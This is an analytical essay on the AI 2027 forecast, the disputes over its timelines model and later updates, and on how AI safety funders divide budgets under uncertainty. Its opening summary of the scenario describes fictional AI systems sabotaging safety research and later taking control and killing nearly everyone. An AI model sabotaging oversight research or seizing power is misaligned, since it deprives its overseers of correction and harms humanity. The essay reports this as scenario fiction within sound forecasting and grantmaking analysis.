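The story runs month by month from mid-2025. By early 2026, AI is speeding up progress on AI software to 1.5 times what people could achieve alone. In early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's systems then improve themselves until, within about a year, they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

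AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 AI systems control almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works, although nobody could be confident that it would. The authors thought the first ending was more likely.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained the approach in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He and his co-authors knew that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even if each was improbable. For example, they had to choose what goals the AI systems would have, and gave their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

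Choosing the most likely event at each step would not have made AI 2027 realistic either. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, most likely nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%.

When the work began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he saw a 50% chance that it would arrive by then. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, and changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the published timelines model was mainly a way to explain their reasoning and was not the source of the story.

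### A growth curve that reaches infinity

The model forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods used METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete. The forecasters started from tasks that take a human 15 minutes and estimated when AI could complete tasks of a threshold length. Lifland set the threshold at 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster, set it at 1.5 months.

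In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who simulated the optimizer's curse, published a long critique of the model and its code. The forecasters had given about 40% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. They gave roughly another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings is

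4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

After 45 months, the curve has doubled infinitely many times, so the task length is infinite whatever the starting length. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a threshold, leaving out the model's further acceleration from AI's help with research.

| Start and threshold | Doublings needed | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
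|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

AI starts out 60 billion times worse in the last row than in the first, but on the superexponential curve it reaches the threshold only about 16 months later.

titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period but saw little reason to choose this one. The forecasters had argued that a system able to do month-long tasks needs few extra skills to do two-month tasks. titotal suspected the opposite, since an amateur can finish a week's work by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience.

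METR had published about 11 data points, too few to settle the matter. Even a simplified version of the model had six parameters, and the full version had at least nine, many of them set by judgement. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the same points almost equally well, but one predicts an infinite task length by 2030 and the other a length of a few months.

There were also problems with how the forecasters had presented their work. A graph they shared widely did not match the model. Their second method appeared to rely on a curve fitted to another test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

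titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, only to people basing major life decisions on them. The critique's advice was to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and promised to make clear that even their "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research. Lifland also acknowledged that the forecast did not say prominently how much it depended on judgement. He hesitated to add a warning because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless.

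They stood by the decision to publish, arguing that no one could test every part of such a model against data without leaving out important factors, and that a "least bad" model at least lets others see and criticise the reasoning. This is a good reason to publish a model but not to trust its dates, which belong to the category Sarma and colleagues graded lowest for robustness.

By the time of the critique, Lifland had updated the model, though his colleagues had not yet reviewed the new version in depth. In the new version, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 was 25 to 40%. Someone who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted everything else would still get a chance of more than 10%. The chance could be lower, since titotal also disputed much of the rest of the model.

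The dispute affected the authors' views. In July 2025 Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because a METR experiment had found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

### Whether doing nothing is safer

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, praised titotal's technical criticism but disagreed with the advice. She argued that people who carry on as before because a forecast is unreliable are also betting on another forecast, usually an unstated one in which their current plans keep making sense. She thinks extreme uncertainty should include a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes, and that far more people are doing too little about it than too much.

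Ma looked for life decisions that people had based on such forecasts. These decisions included moving into AI safety work, saving more, giving savings to AI safety organisations, and postponing children, doctorates or house purchases. Ma considers them tolerable hedges because none would do irreversible damage if AGI arrived late.

That is too generous to some of them. Postponing a child for three years may make little difference to a 25-year-old, but a 40-year-old could lose the chance. Anyone who postpones also assumes that the uncertainty will end on schedule. Someone who decided in April 2025 to wait until Kokotajlo's median date would have expected to wait until 2028, but nine months later that date had moved to December 2030.

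Ma's general point survives these objections. If we should avoid actions that could backfire badly, we should apply the same test to staying put.

### Which decisions needed the date

The dispute over the superexponential curve affects whether the updated model puts the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40% or only a little over 10%. Whether that difference matters for a decision depends on the decision's break-even probability. The break-even figures below are illustrative.

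| Decision | Chance of early arrival needed | Justified at 25 to 40%? | Justified at just over 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government writes a contingency plan | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| A student leaves university two years early to work on AI safety | 20% | Yes | No |
| A household spends its retirement savings | 90% | No | No |

Only the student's decision depends on who is right about the curve. The authors' figures never supported the household's decision. The AI Futures Project objects to newspaper articles that implied it had been confident about 2027.

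Many career changes require an even less precise forecast than the government's plan does. A 30-year-old deciding whether to work on AI safety may have good reason to do so if AGI could arrive at any time in the next three decades, so moving the median from 2028 to 2035 makes little difference. Sarma and colleagues compare early AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend that governments include early AGI among such contingencies.

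Some uses of the scenario don't depend on its probability. The authors tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find one with believable geopolitics. They concluded that a short, last-minute slowdown was a fragile plan. In July 2026 they published AI 2040, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lawfare calls their method "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by setting out in detail how it would work in practice. This can expose a gap in a policy even if every date in the scenario is wrong.

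### Whether AI governance has robust plans

Ma also doubts that AI governance has the kind of robust plans titotal recommends. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might do best to join a state government or work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade building expertise. Trying to do some of each may achieve little on either timeline.

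Suppose the three careers have these values.

| Plan | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Take a policy job now | 60 | 20 |
| Train for ten years | 0 | 50 |
| Do some of both | 25 | 30 |

The policy job has the highest expected value if the chance of early arrival is above one third, and training has the highest if it is below. The compromise is never best, and even at one third it is worth about 28 units, compared with 33 for each of the others. The worst-case rule still selects the compromise because it never produces less than 25 units. A robust plan exists here, but the example supports Ma's complaint that such plans may not be very good.

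The example is sensitive to the payoffs. If the compromise were worth 35 units in both cases, it would be the best plan for probabilities between 30% and 37.5%. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and Ma concedes that in governance, overreacting may do more harm than underreacting, for instance by damaging people's credibility.

The claim is less convincing for whole governments, since technical expertise helps them on any timeline. But expertise alone would probably not be enough if AI went from automating programming to superintelligence in a year, as it does in the scenario.

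Ma describes a further trap in which people need a good model to know whether to act quickly, but if time is short, it may run out before anyone can build and check one. This is a reason not to wait for a model that would satisfy a physicist, but it doesn't help people decide which imperfect model to believe.

### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the authors' medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

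| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the move to later dates by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the return to earlier dates in April mainly to faster progress in AI programming. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the task length needed to automate programming from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgement about what the data meant, of the kind titotal had criticised.

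In the latest update, from August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Over 16 months, his median had moved about two and a half years later and then most of the way back. Anyone who planned around it would have had to change course twice. But even when his median was furthest away, he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so a plan that needed only a substantial chance of early arrival could have stayed the same.

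The August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They also rely less on METR's task lengths. The authors' preferred method now uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They forecast an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, the automated coder requires U, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

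d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. They give 21 months, or about May 2028. The curve no longer reaches infinity, but the inputs are still very uncertain. With a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, the date is spring 2030. With an uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is about May 2027.

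Two other methods, based on company revenue and METR's task lengths, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the inputs.

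### The early predictions and what happened

The AI Futures Project has also checked its forecast against events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90% of the prediction.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
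| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI was valued at this by October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

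The forecast's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. In February 2026 the authors were unsure whether AI could yet hack well without human help, as the story had predicted. AISI's cyber range results from later that year make that prediction look much better.

The overall score depends on how you calculate it. It rises from 65% to 75% if you average the individual predictions instead of the categories they fall into, because nearly half the predictions concern computing power. METR's task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted in a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph the authors first shared.

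A good record so far is only weak evidence for the disputed curve, because very different curves can look similar for the first year or two, and the stricter tests come later. In a typical run of the original model that matches the story's dates, METR's task length reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. It was 3.1 hours in early May, so it would have to double about every six weeks, compared with about every four months in the authors' April estimates.

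### Judging the decisions separately from the forecast

The arrival of superhuman AI in 2027 wouldn't show that the original model was sound, nor would its absence refute a forecast that gave it a 25 to 40% chance. The outcome is also a poor guide to whether people acted sensibly. Someone who spent their savings in 2025 because they were certain about 2027 made a mistake, even if the date turns out to be right. Changing careers because a 10% chance was enough may have been a good choice, even if AGI takes another 20 years.

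titotal's warning therefore applies to people who treated the date as established, and Ma's defence to those who needed only a modest chance. The student in the table is in between, and can't settle the matter by studying the model more closely, because the data don't determine its curve. Changing the decision may work better. Suppose leaving university would gain 40 units if AGI arrives early and lose 10 if it arrives late, which is why the student needs a 20% chance. If a year's leave of absence would gain just as much but lose only 4, the student needs a chance of only about 9%, and even the lower figure of just over 10% is enough.

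## Dividing a budget for AI safety and governance

A foundation can hedge more easily than a student because it can divide its money among many projects, but it still has to work out which projects would help. In 2021 this was the main difficulty for Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He was confident that the laws, policies and institutions around advanced AI mattered a great deal. But in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he recalls writing at the time that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome.

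People who had studied the subject for years disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Open Philanthropy therefore spent much of its AI governance money on research into which goals to pursue and on training people who might be useful later.

### What specialists agreed on

Open Philanthropy also commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Researchers contacted 229 specialists in late 2022 and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, "develop better malaria vaccines" would be an intermediate goal.

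The think tank asks people who read the results to follow a policy on sharing them. Its public announcement gives the questions but not the answers, so readers can't tell from it which goals had broad support, which divided the respondents, or whether the popular goals were the vaguer ones. The answers are also dated. In a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a team member notes that ChatGPT came out after the survey and made new policies possible, so the list of goals now has some odd omissions.

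A 2023 survey fits the idea that broad goals attract agreement. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* asked 51 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and on average they agreed with all 50. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside auditors, restrict how people use their models, and pay people to attack their systems to find faults.

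Someone who wants auditors to be able to block a release and someone who wants a voluntary annual review can both agree with that statement about auditors. A funder has to pick an auditor, decide which models it will examine and ask what will happen after a bad result. The survey doesn't show that vagueness caused the agreement, since respondents may have agreed because the measures are good. Researchers could test this by asking about broad and detailed versions of the same measure.

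By 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name 12 specific goals for American policy, including licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of advanced chips, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Many experts opposed each one, and Muehlhauser warned that any of them could do more harm than good. Muehlhauser had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research in 2022 but weakly opposed them by 2023, partly because they might bring dangerous AI sooner, and said more analysis could reverse that view again. A foundation that had funded advocacy for the subsidies in 2022 would have promoted a policy that Muehlhauser weakly opposed a year later.

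### How a large funder explains its grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has become much more willing to spend. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

One reason for the increase is that its staff think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within a few years. They also expect other donors to give much more soon. They think money is worth more to organisations now than it will be in two years, because organisations take time to hire and plan.

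The foundation thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive. One team looks for projects that would help if transformative AI came within a few years, while the other AI teams are organized by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates.

The foundation makes some very large grants within this broad mix, including $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

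Staff time now limits Coefficient Giving more than money does. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May 2026, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The foundation answered that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other donors, because more spending would do some good but not enough to meet the foundation's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. Other donors therefore shouldn't assume that the foundation has examined and rejected a project that lacks money.

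These accounts explain the foundation's decisions but give little evidence about results. Rapid growth in spending could mean that the foundation found many excellent projects or that it lowered its standard. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that moving money is not its goal and says it still turns down good proposals.

### Splitting money between short and long timelines

Suppose a funder divides its budget between work that helps only if transformative AI arrives soon and work that helps only if it arrives later. Let p be the probability that it arrives soon, and x the share of the budget for short-timeline work. The numbers a and b measure how valuable each kind of work is if its timeline turns out to be right.

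With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The part of the expected benefit that depends on the split is then

p × a × ln(x) + (1 − p) × b × ln(1 − x).

At the best split, an extra dollar is equally useful on either side, so pa ÷ x = (1 − p)b ÷ (1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

If p is 30%, a is 2 and b is 1, the short-timeline share is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46%. The table compares this with two other assumptions about returns. With square-root returns, four times the spending produces twice the benefit.

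| Chance of short timelines | Short-timeline share, logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| 30% | 46% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% | 57% | 64% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 100% |

With linear returns, the whole budget switches when p passes the break-even probability of one third, whereas under logarithmic returns a small error in p leads to a small error in the split.

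For example, suppose the funder uses 30% when it should have used 50%. With logarithmic returns, the error is equivalent to losing about 8% of its budget. With linear returns, the funder spends nothing on short timelines and loses the equivalent of half its budget. If the right figure was 10%, the logarithmic split loses the equivalent of about 16% of the budget, while the linear one happens to be correct. Diminishing returns therefore let a funder be less precise, though they don't make every error small. They also keep it from switching abruptly between strategies when forecasters change their minds, as AI 2027's lead author did twice in 16 months.

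The values a and b matter as much as the probability. With p still at 30%, the short-timeline share rises from 30% to 63% when a rises from 1 to 4. Nobody has measured these values, so a funder that spends months refining p and a few minutes choosing a value for a has probably misjudged where it is most uncertain.

The formula also describes the best division of all funders' combined spending on these problems, not of each funder's own budget. Suppose all funders together spend 100 units, and this funder controls 20 of them. The others put 70 into long-timeline work and 10 into short-timeline work. The best total for short timelines is 46, so this funder should put all 20 units there. If several funders noticed the same gap and didn't talk to each other, they could easily overfill it.

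The formula doesn't fit some projects, such as an evaluation team that is useful on either timeline or a project that achieves nothing below a certain size.

### Choosing research areas from an expert survey

Funders also have to choose among kinds of research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area.

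Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first, on importance, was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was whether another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

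The highest score, 21.25, went to research on predicting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. Only four people rated its tractability and only three rated its importance, all giving it 5. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, the score would have fallen to 19.1, level with the area in fifth place. One respondent worried that this research could help developers build more capable AI, which might cancel out the benefit to safety.

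Lower in the ranking, research on the safety of interacting AI systems scored 17.63, based on seven people's ratings. Research on better evaluation methods scored 17.4, based on 14 ratings of importance and 15 of tractability. If one of the seven people had rated tractability one point lower or higher, the first area's score would have fallen to 17.0, below fifteenth place, or risen to 18.3, a tie for eighth. The same change by one person would have moved the score for evaluation methods only to 17.1 or 17.7.

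The published list also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the area on interacting systems averaged 3.86 for tractability, and another averaged 3.5. Removing both moves evaluation methods from fourteenth to twelfth, the rank the researchers give it elsewhere.

A funder can shrink the scores towards an average, as it would with any weakly supported estimate. The table does this by adding five imaginary raters who each give every area a score of 13, an assumed average. If an area's two questions received different numbers of ratings, the table uses the lower number.

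| Research area | Ratings | Published score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities | 3 | 21.25 | 16.1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 17.3 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 18.59 | 17.3 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 7 | 17.63 | 15.7 |
| Evaluation methods | 14 | 17.40 | 16.2 |

After the adjustment, the top-ranked area falls to fourth of these five. The gaps are still small, and adding raters wouldn't remove a bias they all shared. The survey encouraged people to rate areas they knew well, and researchers may overrate their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the responses were anonymous.

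Support for evaluations as a group is much firmer than support for any area's exact rank. Six of the top ten areas involve improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The five areas on which respondents agreed most all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. A funder could therefore invite proposals across that group and choose among them by the quality of the teams, instead of reserving money for the top-ranked area.

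The survey may be less useful to a very large funder, because its tractability question specified $10 million. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Someone with $100 million to spend over five years might rate that area very differently. The survey also left out governance, and 29 of the 105 areas had too few ratings to rank.

### General capacity and specific bets

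A funder that is unsure which threat matters most can pay for general capacity that may be useful in many futures, such as training, evaluation teams and new organisations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for small, early grants to new projects and suggests that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

More capacity isn't automatically good, though. Someone who learns about AI through a safety grant may later help a company build more powerful systems. A funder that only trains people and waits for proposals may also leave specific jobs undone. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody suitable applies. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications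 of how AI models should behave.

A cautious board that funds only projects nobody disputes will exclude most of what is worth funding and favour broad measures that nobody has a reason to object to. Suppose five reviewers each recognise a good project 70% of the time and wrongly approve a bad one 30% of the time, independently of one another. If all five must agree, they approve only 17% of good projects and almost no bad ones. If three are enough, they approve 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones. Requiring all five to agree still makes sense for a grant that could do serious, permanent harm.

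Specific bets offer much larger rewards. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to justify the rest. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing 30 times its cost. The average return is three times the cost, but if a funder backs ten independent projects, there is a 35% chance that they all fail. With 30 projects, the chance is 4%. This protection disappears if every project assumes the same threat, because one wrong assumption would make them all fail. The funder also has to be able to recognise a success, or it may keep paying for failures.

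Making more grants also takes more people. The Transformative AI Fund's grants will typically be below $150,000. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who had to distribute $30 million a year in grants of $150,000 would need to make 200 of them, or about four a week, and could hardly investigate any. Dividing money among many projects can also leave all of them with too little. If ten teams each need 20 units to hire a competent staff, dividing 100 units equally gives each team half of what it needs, while fully funding five teams lets those five hire the staff they need.

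Funders can share some of the work of judging projects. On Lightcone Commons, a donor platform, they can follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust and split the cost of a project with others. This makes small grants easier to assess, but if most donors follow the same few evaluators, they will repeat those evaluators' mistakes.

### Worldview diversification

The formula for splitting a budget requires a common unit for a and b. Funders may not have one when they compare AI safety with malaria nets, because the comparison depends on how much they care about future generations and how much they trust speculative arguments. Open Philanthropy responded with worldview diversification, which means giving a share of the money to each of several defensible sets of beliefs and values, even if one of them seems best.

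Coefficient Giving still funds very different causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money that brings the foundation's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, close to what the foundation expects to commit to AI safety.

Dividing a budget among worldviews is most justified when they value different things, so that a funder can't rank them by calculation without first assuming that one is right. It also prevents a single philosophical mistake from misdirecting the whole budget. Within AI safety, a funder often doesn't need this approach, because diminishing returns already justify supporting several kinds of work.

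The main weakness of dividing a budget among worldviews is that someone has to decide what counts as a worldview. Suppose a foundation divides its money equally between global health and AI safety. If it then treats short and long AI timelines as separate worldviews and keeps the shares equal, AI safety's share rises from half to two-thirds without any new evidence. Fixed shares can also force a funder to back weak projects in one area while turning down excellent ones in another.

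The parts of a diversified budget can work against each other too. One team might pay for advocacy to slow AI down while another pays for advocacy to increase government spending on AI research. Each grant could be reasonable on its own, yet together they might achieve nothing. A funder should compare its teams' goals before approving their budgets. If it is clueless about whether either goal would do more good than harm, dividing the money helps only when the goals' side effects tend to offset each other.

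### Staged grants and review points

A funder can limit the cost of a mistake by paying in stages. Suppose a project costs 10 units and has a 20% chance of producing 60 units of benefit. If the funder pays the full amount at the start, its average gain is 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2 units. Now suppose it can first pay 2 units for a trial that reliably shows whether the project will succeed, and pay the other 8 only if it will. Its expected cost falls to 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 units, and its average gain rises to 12 − 3.6 = 8.4.

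Staging can also weaken the project. Good researchers may not leave secure jobs for a six-month contract, and the team may spend much of the trial preparing for its review. In this example, staging is still better unless it cuts the project's chance of success from 20% to below about 8%. The advantage would be much smaller if the trial gave unclear results, as trials of research often do.

Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research over the next two years and $68 million to the research institute Epoch AI over three. Commitments this long let an organisation hire people, but they give the funder fewer chances to change course. It makes sense to fund new teams with uncertain plans in stages and to make longer commitments to proven teams.

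At each review point, the funder should ask questions whose answers could change the grant, such as whether any company has used the team's tests to delay a release or whether another group has reproduced the team's main result. "Is the project making progress?" is too easy to answer with yes. The review should also check the assumptions behind the grant, because a team can meet every target after the threat it was meant to address has become unimportant. The funder could call an early review if a trigger occurs, such as the automation of most AI research.

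### Holding money in reserve

Unspent money can pay for a better project later, or keep a good organisation running when another donor leaves. Saving it also gives the funder time to learn, which helps if useful information is likely to arrive soon.

The argument for spending quickly depends partly on how much other donors will spend. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. If the field's spending triples in two years, a dollar held back has to triple as well to do the same amount of good. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away, across all causes. The tripling example assumes that the quality of opportunities stays the same. If there are also many more good organisations in two years, a delayed dollar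 loses less of its value.

The new money might not arrive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes, but its share price could still fall. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hit several of them at once.

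Another of Chen's commenters suggests this may not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in such a world. That is plausible if the crash happens because AI has stopped improving. But Chen points out that a government might shut down one company in favour of another. AI could then remain just as dangerous while the donors who worry about it became poorer.

These possibilities affect how a funder should invest its reserve. It should keep money already promised to grantees in assets that don't depend on AI. It should do the same with money for long-timeline work, which becomes more important if AI stalls. The funder could reasonably keep some of the short-timeline money in AI shares, which would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, but it would then profit from companies it may need to criticise.

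A reserve can also become an excuse for not acting. Cari Tuna, co-founder of Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that "uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction". She was talking about lead poisoning, which harms children irreversibly while funders deliberate. A funder can avoid endless delay by setting a date on which it will either spend the reserve or explain in writing what it expects to learn by waiting longer.

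### A checklist for one grant

Before approving a grant, a funder can use the earlier steps as a list of questions. The table gives answers for the targeted programme in the two-grant example.

| Question | Answer for the targeted programme |
|---|---|
| Which claims does the grant depend on, and how strong is the evidence for each? | AI is a serious danger (strong), and this threat is real (weak, with a best guess of 40%) |
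| What else could the money do? | Pay for the evaluation team, worth 30 units in any case, so the break-even probability is 30% |
| Is the evidence good enough for these stakes? | The best guess favours the programme, but the moderate-confidence range of 20 to 60% includes the break-even point |
| When would the grant fail, and would a different version cope? | It does badly if the threat is unlikely. With a third of the money for the programme and the rest for the team, the funder still gets 20 units if there is no threat |
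| Which finding would change the choice? | A negative result from a study that is right 80% of the time |
| Can the funder stop or change the grant? | Only if it negotiates a right to cancel the two-year contract after one year |
| Could the grant do harm? | The example assumes not. Otherwise, the funder should write down why it would go ahead anyway |
| What are other funders doing, and do this funder's other grants share the same assumption? | The funder needs to ask before deciding how much to give |
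| Who will review the grant, when, and on what evidence? | The board, at the end of the first year, using the study |

These answers suggest a combined plan. In the first year, the programme gets a third of the money and the evaluation team gets the rest, while researchers do the study. In the second year, all the money goes to the programme if the result is positive and to the team if it is negative. The next table gives the expected value of each plan before the cost of the study, assuming linear returns and equal benefits in each year.

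| Probability that the threat is real | Combined plan | Programme for two years | Evaluation team for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 5 | 30 |
| 40% | 41 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 30 |

At the best guess, the combined plan is about as good as the programme alone, and it is far better if the threat turns out to be unlikely. If the programme got all the first year's money, the plan would be worth 44 units at a probability of 40%, but only 16 at 5%. A funder that can't accept less than 30 units should still choose the evaluation team. The combined plan also works only if the programme's specialists accept a smaller budget and a one-year contract, so the funder should ask them before commissioning the study.
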